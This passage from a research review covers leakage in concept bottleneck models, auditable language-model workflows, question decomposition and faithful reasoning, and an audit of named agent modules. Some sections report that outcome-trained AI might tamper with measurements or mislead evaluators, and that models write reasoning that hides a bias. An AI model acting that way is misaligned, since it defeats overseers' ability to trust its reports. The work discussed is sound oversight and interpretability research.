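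The models that Parisini and colleagues trained on this task behaved much like that. With independent training and yes-or-no values, the first module's numbers for c₁ clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a group of uncertain cases around 0.5. With joint training and λ = 1, the numbers also varied with c₂ and with the answer, although the reports were about as accurate as before. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of the numbers resembled the answer more than the concept. Interventions steadily improved the accuracy of the independently trained model, but models with more leakage responded worse. This is because an intervention can remove information that the second module uses, as in the invented example above. Replacing 0.4 with the true value of 0 corrects the number for c₁, but a second module that relied on the 0.4 to recognise c₂ will now get the answer wrong.

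Researchers noticed the problem soon after the design appeared. Koh and colleagues had already found that models trained with a low λ responded poorly to interventions. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. They found that a module could predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a second module can get information about other concepts or the answer from the exact values it receives.

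Mahinpei and colleagues also found that sequential training leaks about as much as joint training. Leakage therefore doesn't require the first module to have learned to pass on extra information. In sequential training, that module gets no feedback about the answer, so training doesn't reward it for doing so. But its confidence depends on many features of the input. Its confidence might be lower for blurred contracts, or for contracts from small firms, and a second module trained on its outputs can learn to use these differences.

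### Measuring leakage

For each concept, Parisini and colleagues calculate a task leakage score:

score = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

For the invented module above, this is 0.5 / 0.81, or about 0.62. A similar score covers each pair of concepts. To test the scores, the researchers used three artificial datasets to train pairs of models that looked equally good by ordinary measures. They then replaced all the reports with true values and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a second module trained on true values from the start.

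| Dataset | Form of report and λ | Concept accuracy (%) | Answer accuracy (%) | Shortfall with true concepts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data | Probability, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Numerical data | Unbounded score, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded score, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded score, λ = 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| Solid shapes | Probability, λ = 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
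| Solid shapes | Probability, λ = 0.01 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.4 |

The last model predicted every concept and every answer correctly, but when its concept values were replaced with the true ones, it was right only about a third of the time. Its predicted values were already on the correct side of the cut-off, so the replacement corrected no mistakes. It only removed the decimals, which most of the model's accuracy depended on.

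The leakage scores correctly identified the worse model in each pair. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task leakage score and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure of leakage, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and that measure was also high for models that used yes-or-no reports and independent training, which should not leak. The new score had its lowest correlation, 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, one of only two real-world datasets. A correlation that low explains about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall between models, so developers can use the score as a warning but still need to try interventions.

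Intervention results can also be misleading. The model leaks if accuracy falls when someone enters the true concept values, but it may still leak even if accuracy rises, because the second module can respond to corrections while using extra information.

Parisini and colleagues identified several causes of leakage. One is a low λ. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values sometimes stopped the model from learning the task at all. Reports that can carry more information than the concept needs also leak more. For yes-or-no concepts, unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities.

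A third cause of leakage is a concept list that omits something the task requires. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the list doesn't include this. Training may then lead the first module to encode signs of spread in the number for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. In the experiments, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

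The last cause is a problem for transparency because developers often choose a very simple second module, which just adds up weighted concepts, so that a person can read the weights. If the true relationship is more complicated, training can move the complexity into the reports, as happened in 7 of 9 comparisons. A more readable second module can therefore make the reports less trustworthy.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage differently. They ask what the reports reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

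I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the reports together. The more the second outperforms the first, the more leakage there is. They tested the method on artificial data, controlling how much extra information went into the reports. In nearly all set-ups, the estimates fell as they reduced this information, though how smoothly depended on the type of classifier. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information, so small values deserve little trust.

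The two definitions of leakage can disagree. In the toy task, the true concepts already determine the answer, so nobody who knows them can learn more about it from the reports. Leakage is therefore zero by the definition of Makonnen and colleagues, but the invented module scores 0.62 on the measure of Parisini and colleagues. That measure takes one concept at a time, so an auditor can use it to check whether a report is only about its own concept, which she would need to know before correcting an individual report. She can use the Makonnen definition to check whether something outside the list of concepts, such as a postcode, could have affected the decision.

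Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the way researchers set up training. Training rewards a report for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more, so a report could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement. They propose penalising I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information a report reveals about the input to someone who already knows the concept, where zⱼ is the report before conversion to a probability. In practice, training pulls zⱼ towards 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, and adds random noise. Small differences, such as that between probabilities of 0.93 and 0.97, should then mostly disappear in the noise.

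They also point out that ordinary interventions use a workaround. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to infinity on the unbounded scale, so researchers can't enter it. Instead, they look at the numbers the module usually produces and enter the 95th percentile for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false". If the number also carries other information, this brings in whatever tends to accompany very high or very low values.

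### The dispute over harm

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, accepts that leakage can be harmful but argues that trying to eliminate it is a mistake, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. Labelling concepts is expensive, and developers can rarely think of every relevant concept beforehand. A system that must recognise reptiles will struggle if nobody listed "scales". A model that can use only an incomplete list will often be too inaccurate for practical use, so the missing information has to reach the second module some other way.

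Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the bird list from 112 concepts to 22. An independently trained model then identified the correct species 47.61% of the time. A second model, which based its decisions on the 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers that could carry any information, reached 73.31%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with scores of 93.90 for the first and 93.65 for the second on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect result is 100.

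Critics usually object that a leaky model is less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that they seldom define interpretability, and that the leaky model is as good or better by the measures they normally use. Without a definition, no experiment could prove the objection wrong.

This seems a fair criticism of how researchers have argued, but the objection can easily be made testable by checking whether the system ever gives different answers for two inputs with identical yes-or-no concepts. A second module that receives only the yes-or-no values will always give the same answer for both, while the model with 500 extra numbers must sometimes give different ones, or the extra numbers would be useless. This difference matters more than the average quality of the reports to a rejected loan applicant whose trace matches that of an approved one.

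Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, whether it leaks or not. This confuses explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining why a model gave its answer. Twenty-two concepts may not explain the bird's species, but if the model doesn't leak, they can fully explain its answer, even a wrong one, because an auditor could recompute it from the reports.

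Espinosa Zarlenga also offers more direct evidence by comparing the five largest weights for each species, which is possible because both second modules add up weighted inputs. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the leaky and the independently trained model, compared with 4.45 between two training runs of the independent model. The named concepts evidently kept much of their role, which is surprising given that the leaky model had 522 inputs available. However, 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so the comparison shows how the model uses the concepts but not how much of the answer comes from them.

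The case is stronger for interventions. Critics claimed that leakage makes models respond badly to corrections, and several leaky models do. With the list of 22 concepts, some hardly responded. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding an intervention loss to training, meaning the task loss computed after all the reports are replaced with true values. The model with 500 extra numbers then became highly responsive without losing accuracy. A leaky system can therefore respond to corrections if its developers train it to.

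Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the reports, R, to carry all the information about the answer Y that the input X contains and the concepts C lack: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Localisation requires everything a concept contributes to the answer to be in the part of the report that an intervention changes. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these conditions alone can't guarantee a good response, because the second module might still misuse what it receives.

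In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove how much harm that can do. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote this later paper, so it refines the defence more than it attacks it. The proof uses a small artificial system. With one convenient choice of numbers, the correct answer is C + 10U, where C and U are each 0 or 1. Only C is on the concept list. The first module misreads C in 1% of cases. An extra channel carries 0 if U equals the *reported* C and 1 if they differ, and the second module works out U from this value and the reported C.

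Suppose C is 1, U is 0, and the first module misreports C as 0. The extra value is 0, because U equals the reported C. The second module correctly computes U as 0 and outputs 0. The right answer is 1, so the error is 1. An auditor now corrects C to 1. The extra value is still 0, so the second module computes U as 1 and outputs 11. Her correction increases the error from 1 to 10. Averaged over all cases, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. The system meets the localisation condition exactly and comes close to meeting the sufficiency condition. With other numbers, the increase in error could be arbitrarily large.

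The example is contrived, and the intervention loss would have penalised this second module heavily. But that loss covers only cases where someone corrects every concept, and an auditor with limited time will check only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore studied partial interventions on the bird photographs. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained three models with an extra channel for each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

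Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198 without the intervention loss and lowered it by 0.0019 with it. But even with the intervention loss, the model was at some point worse than before any correction in 91.2% of the sequences. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every increase in loss after a single correction, which cut the share of these harmful sequences to 51.4%. Accuracy before interventions barely changed, at about 78% for all the models. More complete concept lists had fewer harmful sequences, which supports the view that the harm comes from concepts missing from the list.

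The figure of 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because a sequence counts as harmful even if the increase is tiny. The worst increase in a model trained with the intervention loss averaged 0.0054, and the additional penalty reduced it to 0.0004. But these are averages over many photographs, and a small average can hide large errors in individual cases. An auditor works on individual cases, so even with both remedies she can't assume that entering a correct value will bring the answer closer to the truth.

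Espinosa Zarlenga leaves one objection unresolved. Leaked information may include shortcuts, such as a link between postcode and repayment that is unfair or stops holding when conditions change. The reply is that all neural networks can learn shortcuts, so the problem isn't specific to concept models. That is true, but people might well read a list of named concepts as evidence that the model ignored the postcode, while nobody would present a single network's output that way.

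### What the remedies cost

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared several designs in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using the bird photographs and pictures of 50 kinds of animals. They tested the designs on each dataset with a complete and a shortened list of concepts. The figures are percentages of correct answers before any intervention.

| Design | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
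|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network without concepts | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Yes-or-no reports | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| A list of numbers for each concept | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Yes-or-no reports and an extra channel | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Simple classifier given the true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |

Yes-or-no reports are the simplest remedy. The system rounds 0.93 and 0.97 to "stable" before either number reaches the decision module, so the difference between the two applicants disappears. Compared with a single network, this barely lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is complete, but a shortened list lowers it by 17 points on the birds and 24 on the animals.

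The bottom row shows that these losses have different causes. On the animals, even the true values of the nine concepts allow only 76.2% accuracy, so most of the loss comes from gaps in the list. On the birds, the true values of the 22 concepts would allow 84.9%, but the model with yes-or-no reports reached only 47.9%, so most of that shortfall must come from misread concepts. With a long list, a model can misread a few concepts and still identify the species from the others, but a short list leaves fewer others to use. The defence of leakage relies mainly on the test with the shortened bird list, where the extra information seems to make up for poor recognition at least as much as for missing concepts. A first module that recognised concepts better might recover part of the accuracy without any leakage.

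Rounding may not remove leakage entirely. According to Parisini and colleagues, independently trained models with yes-or-no reports have no leakage by design, but Makonnen and colleagues cite Mahinpei's finding that weaker leakage remains even with such reports. The way the second module was trained may explain the difference. If the stability module wrongly reports "unstable" mainly for applicants from one region, its mistakes carry information about the region. A decision module trained on those reports could learn to use that pattern, but one trained on the true concepts could not, because its training data wouldn't contain the mistakes.

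This is the main argument for independent training. Its drawback is that the second module isn't trained on the first module's mistakes, so it can't learn to allow for them. Sequential training does include those mistakes, but the second module can then learn to exploit them again.

Concept embedding models take the opposite approach and make the reports richer. They represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single one, and the second module works from these lists. They were nearly as accurate as a single network on all four tests. But Parisini and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on the birds in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so their predictions can't have depended much on the named concepts. Raising λ didn't help either, because as the models learned each concept better, its list of numbers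 also contained more information about the other concepts.

An explicit extra channel keeps the concepts as yes-or-no values and puts everything else in separate unlabelled numbers. Because this side channel is declared, an auditor at least knows that the named concepts may not account for the whole decision. In the table, it matches or beats a single network except on the animals, where it trails by less than a point. Marcou and colleagues used 20 extra numbers. When they used 500 without the intervention loss, correcting the concepts hardly affected the answers. With the loss, corrections had a strong effect whether there were 20 extra numbers or 500.

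Marcou and colleagues also address the problem of an extra channel of unlabelled numbers that stays the same when a concept changes. Their model learns how the concepts and these numbers vary together, and adjusts the numbers when someone corrects a concept. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, it reached over 90% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for a simple classifier given the true concepts. The unlabelled numbers were therefore still contributing to the answers, and an auditor would still not know what they represented.

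Developers can estimate how much of this problem to expect before building the system. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers, from simple to complicated, on the true concepts alone. If only the complicated classifiers are accurate enough, the second module needs to be more flexible. If none is, the list of concepts is incomplete, and a higher λ will generally not prevent leakage. They conclude that if no further concepts are available, the task is unsuitable for this approach with the data at hand. The bank could run this check on its old loan files if someone first recorded each applicant's true income and job stability.

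## Experiments on language models arranged in steps and roles

A concept bottleneck model can report only on concepts that someone listed in advance. Language models don't need a list, because they can describe whatever they find in a sentence. A module that reads payslips could report that the applicant earned €3,100 in March but that a third of this was a one-off bonus, even if nobody had thought of bonuses when designing the system. But sentences are harder to check than yes-or-no concepts. A payslip can usually be described correctly in many ways, and a language model can write a convincing sentence whether or not it describes what the model computed.

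Developers arrange language models in several ways. In a workflow, ordinary code calls a model several times in a fixed order, with one task per call. In question decomposition, a model splits a question into smaller ones, answers them, and combines the answers. In a multi-agent system, several models, or several copies of one model, take on roles such as planner or critic and send each other messages. Each arrangement produces a plain-language trace with little extra work.

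### Two workflow designs that keep a full record

NormCode, the workflow language of Guan and colleagues, gives each step only the inputs that the plan names. In agent software without this rule, information tends to pile up from step to step. A step in a NormCode plan can look like this:

```
<- summary
    <= summarize the text
    <- raw document
```

The example reads from the bottom up. The raw document is the input, summarizing is the operation, and the summary is the result. A later step that lists only "summary" as its input doesn't receive the document. If the bank built its loan system this way and gave the decision step only the income and stability reports, the applicant's postcode could affect the decision only if one of those reports revealed it.

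NormCode also separates the steps that call a language model from those that only move data, for example by collecting results into a list. The data-moving steps follow fixed rules, so they always give the same output for the same input. Every step has a number, such as 1.3.2, so an auditor can see which steps called the model and what each one received. A compiler translates the plan into plain English so that a lawyer or doctor can check the plan before it runs.

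Guan and colleagues call such workflows "auditable by construction", but neither of their two demonstrations involved an auditor looking for a fault. In one, a plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without a mistake. This shows that the plan was correct, but the test was easy because the plan generates ordinary Python code that does the arithmetic. In the other, NormCode ran its own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps. Guan and colleagues leave studies with lawyers, clinicians and analysts to future work, along with comparisons against other frameworks.

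The isolation is still real and closes the most obvious side channel, but it has gaps. The agents that carry out the steps can hold tools for reading files and running code, and these may reach information that the plan doesn't list. The debugging software records every tool call, so an auditor could at least look for this. The design is also less convenient than ordinary code. Guan and colleagues estimate that a three-step workflow takes about 30 lines in NormCode and could take 10 in Python.

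The Interpretable Context Methodology produces a similar record using numbered folders. Each stage's folder has an instruction file that lists the files to read, the work to do and where to write the result. In one example, the first stage researches a topic, the second writes a script from the research, and the third turns the script into an animated video. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, manages all three stages and hands parts of the work to a smaller model. Between stages, anyone with a text editor can read and change the latest file, and the next stage will work from the changed version.

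The instruction files also limit how much the model reads. A stage typically involves 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, compared with over 40,000 if it loaded everything at once. But this limit seems to depend on the model following the instructions. The animation example runs in a single session with one agent in charge, and nothing in the design stops that agent from opening another folder or using what it read at an earlier stage. In NormCode, by contrast, the software enforces the limit on what the model reads.

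The evidence about users comes from informal conversations. Of 33 people who had used such folders, 30 said they edited a lot at the first and last stages and little in between. *Interpretable Context Methodology* suggests that the middle stages had less room to go wrong because earlier decisions and style guides constrained them. That may be right, but people could also have read the middle files less carefully, and self-reports aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

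At the last stage, most of the editing consisted of finding where the video no longer matched the script, for instance because an animation referred to a phrase that someone had since revised. The paper acknowledges that its folders provide "observability but not traceability". A user can read every file, but if a phrase in the final output sounds wrong, she has to work out which instruction or earlier file caused it. The paper reports no measurements of how long this takes or how often users find the right cause, and no controlled comparison with a single long prompt.

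So both designs make records easy to obtain, and neither has evidence on how well anyone can audit with them.

### The argument for judging steps

Such designs rest on the idea that people should check how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this argument in 2022, writing for Ought, an organisation that was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. They distinguish process-based systems, in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step, from outcome-based systems, in which training adjusts every part to improve the final result. Their example of a process-based system is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not seen a long series of similar telescopes succeed, but they expected this one to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

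One reason to prefer process-based systems is that developers have no results to train on for many important tasks. If a model predicts the effects of a vaccine over several decades, nobody can score the prediction until those decades have passed. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore want to break long tasks into short steps that people can judge now. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones, and summarise the rest. A person can check each of these steps even if she never learns whether the advice was right.

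The other reason is safety. Training on results rewards whatever makes the results look good, and a very capable system might find it easiest to tamper with the measurements or mislead its evaluators. There is less opportunity for this when people approve each component because they understand what it does. The loan system has a milder version of the problem, because its income figure absorbs other facts about the applicant during end-task training. Training the income module to match its figure to the payslips would remove that incentive.

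This argument assumes that people can recognise a good step. A supervisor who approves steps because they look sensible will also reward steps that only look sensible, so the same problem recurs on a smaller scale. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but that needs testing.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe how process-based systems could lose out. Developers can almost always raise a system's overall score with end-task training, which gradually destroys the components' separate meanings. Their example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess. End-task training shaped all three of its networks, so the "states" they pass to each other need not match anything a person would recognise on the board, even though one network predicts how the game will develop and so looks like a model of it. The image modules that took over each other's counting and filtering had the same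 problem.

They concede that vision and language research both started with structured systems and replaced them with networks trained end to end, which performed much better. They hope that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by rejecting any change that blurred the role of one of its components. One commenter doubted that the people maintaining such a system would want this rule, since they would be under strong pressure to improve the overall result. The commenter thought modular systems might win on cost instead, because many companies could share a general vision network rather than each paying to train one.

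Another reader of Ought's essay objected that people have limited time for supervision and might use it better by specifying the desired result more carefully. A 2022 experiment on mathematical word problems provides some evidence on this trade-off. Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on the steps made the reasoning more correct but required more human labels than feedback on the answers did.

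### Ought's trials of decomposition

Before making this argument, Ought had tested part of it with people. In one trial (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. In either case, the expert then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw a single step of the tree. They estimated how likely it was that the subclaim followed from the quotations, or the main claim from the subclaims. A claim passed only if every step passed.

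Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Accuracy rose to 65% when they also saw supporting quotations, and to 69% when they saw subclaims too. With both, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each version after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of cut-offs mattered a lot. With three other settings, accuracy for the full trees was 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought also warns that the data don't show whether the full trees did better than quotations alone.

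In one of the mistakes, the claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both were accurate, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to support the conclusion. With one of the settings, the method wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of these cases judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing.

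Missing context caused other mistakes. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations given with it mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer used these words for immature people in their twenties, which was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a short quotation. An auditor of a modular system could face the same difficulty, since each module's report may look fine without the material the module left out.

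*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers at Ought improved programs that call a language model several times. They began with a simple program and compared its answers with correct ones. To find the step that had failed, they used a viewer that shows the input and output of every call. Then they improved that step, often by splitting it further. If a program misidentified the placebo in a medical trial, for instance, they could see whether it had picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one.

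On test questions that the developers had set aside, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about papers on language processing. The traces helped, but the developers using them knew the program and always had the correct answer. An auditor in the bank may have neither advantage. Reppert and colleagues note that the decompositions worked mostly by helping the model handle long texts. Models have become much better at this since 2023, so the same decompositions might improve accuracy less today.

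Reppert and colleagues cite a related result by Press and colleagues, who found that a model answered about 40% of questions wrongly even when it had answered all their sub-questions correctly. An auditor who checked only the answers to the sub-questions would have found no mistake in those cases, because the model went wrong when combining them.

### Answering sub-questions separately

A language model can also answer correctly but give reasoning that played little part in its answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models can produce reasoning to justify a biased answer without mentioning the bias. The same year, Lanham and colleagues found that a model often gave the same answer after they cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it.

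Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting up the work reduces these problems. They compared three methods:

- In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning in one continuous text and then answers.
- In joint decomposition, it writes sub-questions and their answers in one continuous text and then answers the original question.
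- In separate decomposition, it writes the sub-questions, but a fresh call to the model answers each one without seeing the original question. The model can insert these answers into further sub-questions. A last call receives the original question together with all the sub-questions and their answers.

One test question is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. With separate decomposition, one call could count the members of LostAlone and another those of Guster, and neither call would need to include any mention of the comparison. In the loan system, a call that extracts income from a payslip would not include a note from the branch manager recommending refusal.

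The researchers used 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four collections. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, and added misleading hints to the question, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. The table averages the results over the four collections. The first column gives the results when the model answered directly after seeing worked examples.

| Measure | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Joint decomposition | Separate decomposition |
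|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading hints (points) | −10.5 | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

High sensitivity is desirable because it means the final answer depends on the written reasoning. Separate decomposition had the best result on all three measures of faithfulness. Joint decomposition did well when researchers inserted mistakes, but was more vulnerable to misleading hints than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The question-and-answer format therefore can't explain why separate decomposition resisted the hints so well. It probably did so because the calls that answered the sub-questions didn't include the hints.

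Step-by-step reasoning was 6.3 points more accurate than direct answers. Separate decomposition was only 2.1 points more accurate than direct answers, so isolation removed two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning. This 4.2-point drop is considerable, though it might be acceptable for a loan decision that someone has to defend.

The measures also cover only part of what an auditor would want to know. They show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but the model produces each sub-answer internally, and the trace doesn't show how. Misleading hints in the original question can also affect the model at two points, because it sees that question when it chooses the sub-questions and again when it gives the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that in the last call the model can ignore sub-answers that don't support its final answer, although they expect this to be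 a smaller problem than biased reasoning.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used the model underlying Claude 1.3, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before they answer. Both the benefit of isolation and the loss of accuracy may be larger or smaller with these models. But the older worry remains. In a 2026 paper on AI systems that do scientific work, Zhang and Li report that these systems often answer benchmark questions without using the evidence they are given.

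### Agents that play roles

Giving each agent a role can make a trace more orderly, though not necessarily more faithful. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) presents a system that applies established methods of decision analysis, using GPT-5 by default. One is Vester's Sensitivity Model, a method for finding the factors that drive a complicated situation. Agents playing stakeholders, such as a haulier or a local resident, each propose three to five factors, and another agent merges the duplicates. The language model then scores how strongly each factor influences each of the others, from 0 to 3, and marks the influence as positive or negative.

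Ordinary code does the rest. For each factor, it adds up the scores for the influence it has on others (the active sum) and for the influence others have on it (the passive sum). It compares both sums with the averages over all factors:

| | Passive sum at or below average | Passive sum above average |
|---|---|---|
| Active sum above average | Active | Critical |
| Active sum at or below average | Buffering | Reactive |

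If fuel prices strongly affect many other factors and few factors affect fuel prices, the code labels them "active", meaning they drive the system. An auditor can recompute this label from the scores. To get the scores, the system tells the model to imitate a round table of stakeholders but return only a number and a sign. The trace therefore shows that fuel prices got a 3 for their effect on delivery costs, but not why.

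Another part of the system models a conflict as a game. Two agents with assigned roles take turns proposing moves, and the system builds a tree of possible sequences. A separate agent scores the end of each sequence for both players and adds a short explanation. Code then works backwards from these scores to find the best play. Again, an auditor can repeat the calculation but has to trust the scores. The explanations may help her, but the experiments on biased answers show that a plausible explanation need not be the real reason for a score.

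Pehlke and Jansen ran the sensitivity analysis 100 times on a logistics problem that people had already analysed with the same method. On average, the system's factors matched 55.5% of the 26 in the human study. Where a factor matched, the system gave it the same role as the human study 57% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guesses among four equally common roles. A language model grader rated the system's analyses about as highly as a reconstruction of the human one.

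These results measure how closely the system resembles human analysts, who may themselves have been wrong, and not whether readers can find its mistakes. Pehlke and Jansen state that they are trying to make only the larger steps around the language model's internal computations transparent, not the computations themselves. That aim is reasonable, and it describes most multi-agent systems better than "explainable" does.

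### An audit of 25 named modules

In all the designs so far, each module passes reports to the next. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, the audit mentioned earlier, found that this mostly didn't happen in a system that surrounds a language model with 25 modules. The modules have names such as "theory of mind", "causal reasoning" and "global workspace" (a theory of consciousness in which parts of the mind compete to broadcast information to the rest). For each module, the auditors asked what exactly it computes (with line numbers as evidence), whether the code fits the name, whether the result can change an output, and what else the module changes while it runs.

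In 18 of the 25 modules, the result never reached any output. Four others added only decoration, such as a label in front of a sentence, or unused data. One module carried out a real computation but discarded the result. Another ended in a call to the language model but also computed seven intermediate results that were never used. The last, meant to control actions, recorded every action as successful if the system had no connection to the outside world. None of these seven modules affected which steps the system took.

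Some of the names had little to do with the code:

| Module | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It detected "hallucination" by counting keywords and chose its level of uncertainty at random |
| Causal reasoning | It took the direction of cause and effect from the sign of a correlation, and was right half the time, as guessing would be |
| Global workspace | It gave the same "consciousness" score, 0.3867, to 200 different sets of contents |
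| Holographic memory | It turned text into random numbers, so it found synonyms no more often than chance |
| Intuition | Its confidence rose to the maximum because the system always told it that it had succeeded |

Whenever the memory module stored something, it reset the whole program's shared random number generator as a side effect. This changed the random choices of other modules, including one that decided a result by a virtual coin toss. The memory module had no declared connection to these modules, so an auditor who read only the modules' reports would have had no reason to suspect it.

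The researchers first read the code. They then tested 11 of the 25 modules, and one module from a second system, by changing inputs or internal values and measuring the effect. They had written down 61 criteria before collecting the data (pre-registration), which makes it harder to adjust a prediction to fit the results. The tests confirmed 53 criteria, partly confirmed two and contradicted five, and one result was ambiguous.

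The 53 confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers had already read the code when they made their predictions. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* acknowledges that most of the faults were visible in the code. The researchers also revised one set of criteria twice after trial runs. The tests are still a useful check on the researchers' reading of the code, because they didn't overturn their verdict on any of the 11 modules.

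Two repairs show that the audit could distinguish a broken module from an empty one. The planning module contained a real search algorithm but failed on the example in its own documentation, where it was supposed to reduce a measure of complexity from 12 to 5 and got stuck at 7. Among other faults, it compared the accumulated cost of a plan with a limit on the number of steps. The planner originally solved one of 36 test tasks. It solved 23 after the researchers repaired four faults, and all 36 after they repaired a fifth. They had predicted that the first round of repairs would be enough, and this was one of the five criteria that the results contradicted.

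The second repaired module was a controller that computed adjustments and then discarded them, so changing them had no effect on its output. When the researchers connected the adjustments, the controller's error fell by 52%, from 2.61 to 1.26. They designed the task to suit the controller and report a single run, so this shows that the mechanism can work but not that it is generally useful. Modules such as causal reasoning had nothing to reconnect, and a developer would have to write the missing algorithm.

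The second system was much better built. Its central module calculated how strongly the system's parts depend on each other, and its developers included a sound statistical test to rule out results produced by noise. When the researchers ran this test separately, it correctly gave pure noise a score of zero. In normal operation, however, the system never applied the test because an entry was missing from a table, and the module classified noise as a highly connected system. An auditor who checked the calculation and the test separately would have missed this fault.

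The audit has serious limits. It covers one repository, which the researchers chose and don't name, and one of the 41 modules in the other system. The rate of 18 in 25 therefore can't be used to estimate how common such modules are elsewhere. Language-model agents produced the verdicts from the code, and the researchers didn't check whether a second group of auditors would have agreed. For 14 of the modules, these verdicts are the only evidence. The agents did record line numbers, so anyone with access to the code could check the verdicts. Software outside the repository may also use some of the results that appear unused.

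Even so, the method would be easy to apply to other systems. The bank's auditor could use the same kind of intervention to check whether the decision module responds to the income report at all.

### The pressure to drop readable messages

Readable messages slow a system down and limit how much information its modules can exchange. A language model represents each position in a text by thousands of numbers, and uses these to choose a single token from a vocabulary of, say, 100,000. That choice carries at most 17 bits of information, while the numbers take up 64,000 bits if the model uses 4,000 of them at 16 bits each. Much of this will be redundant or irrelevant to the next module, but some of the information could be useful, such as how close the model came to choosing a different word. Readable messages also take time, because the model has to produce them one token at a time and the receiving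 module has to turn the words back into numbers.

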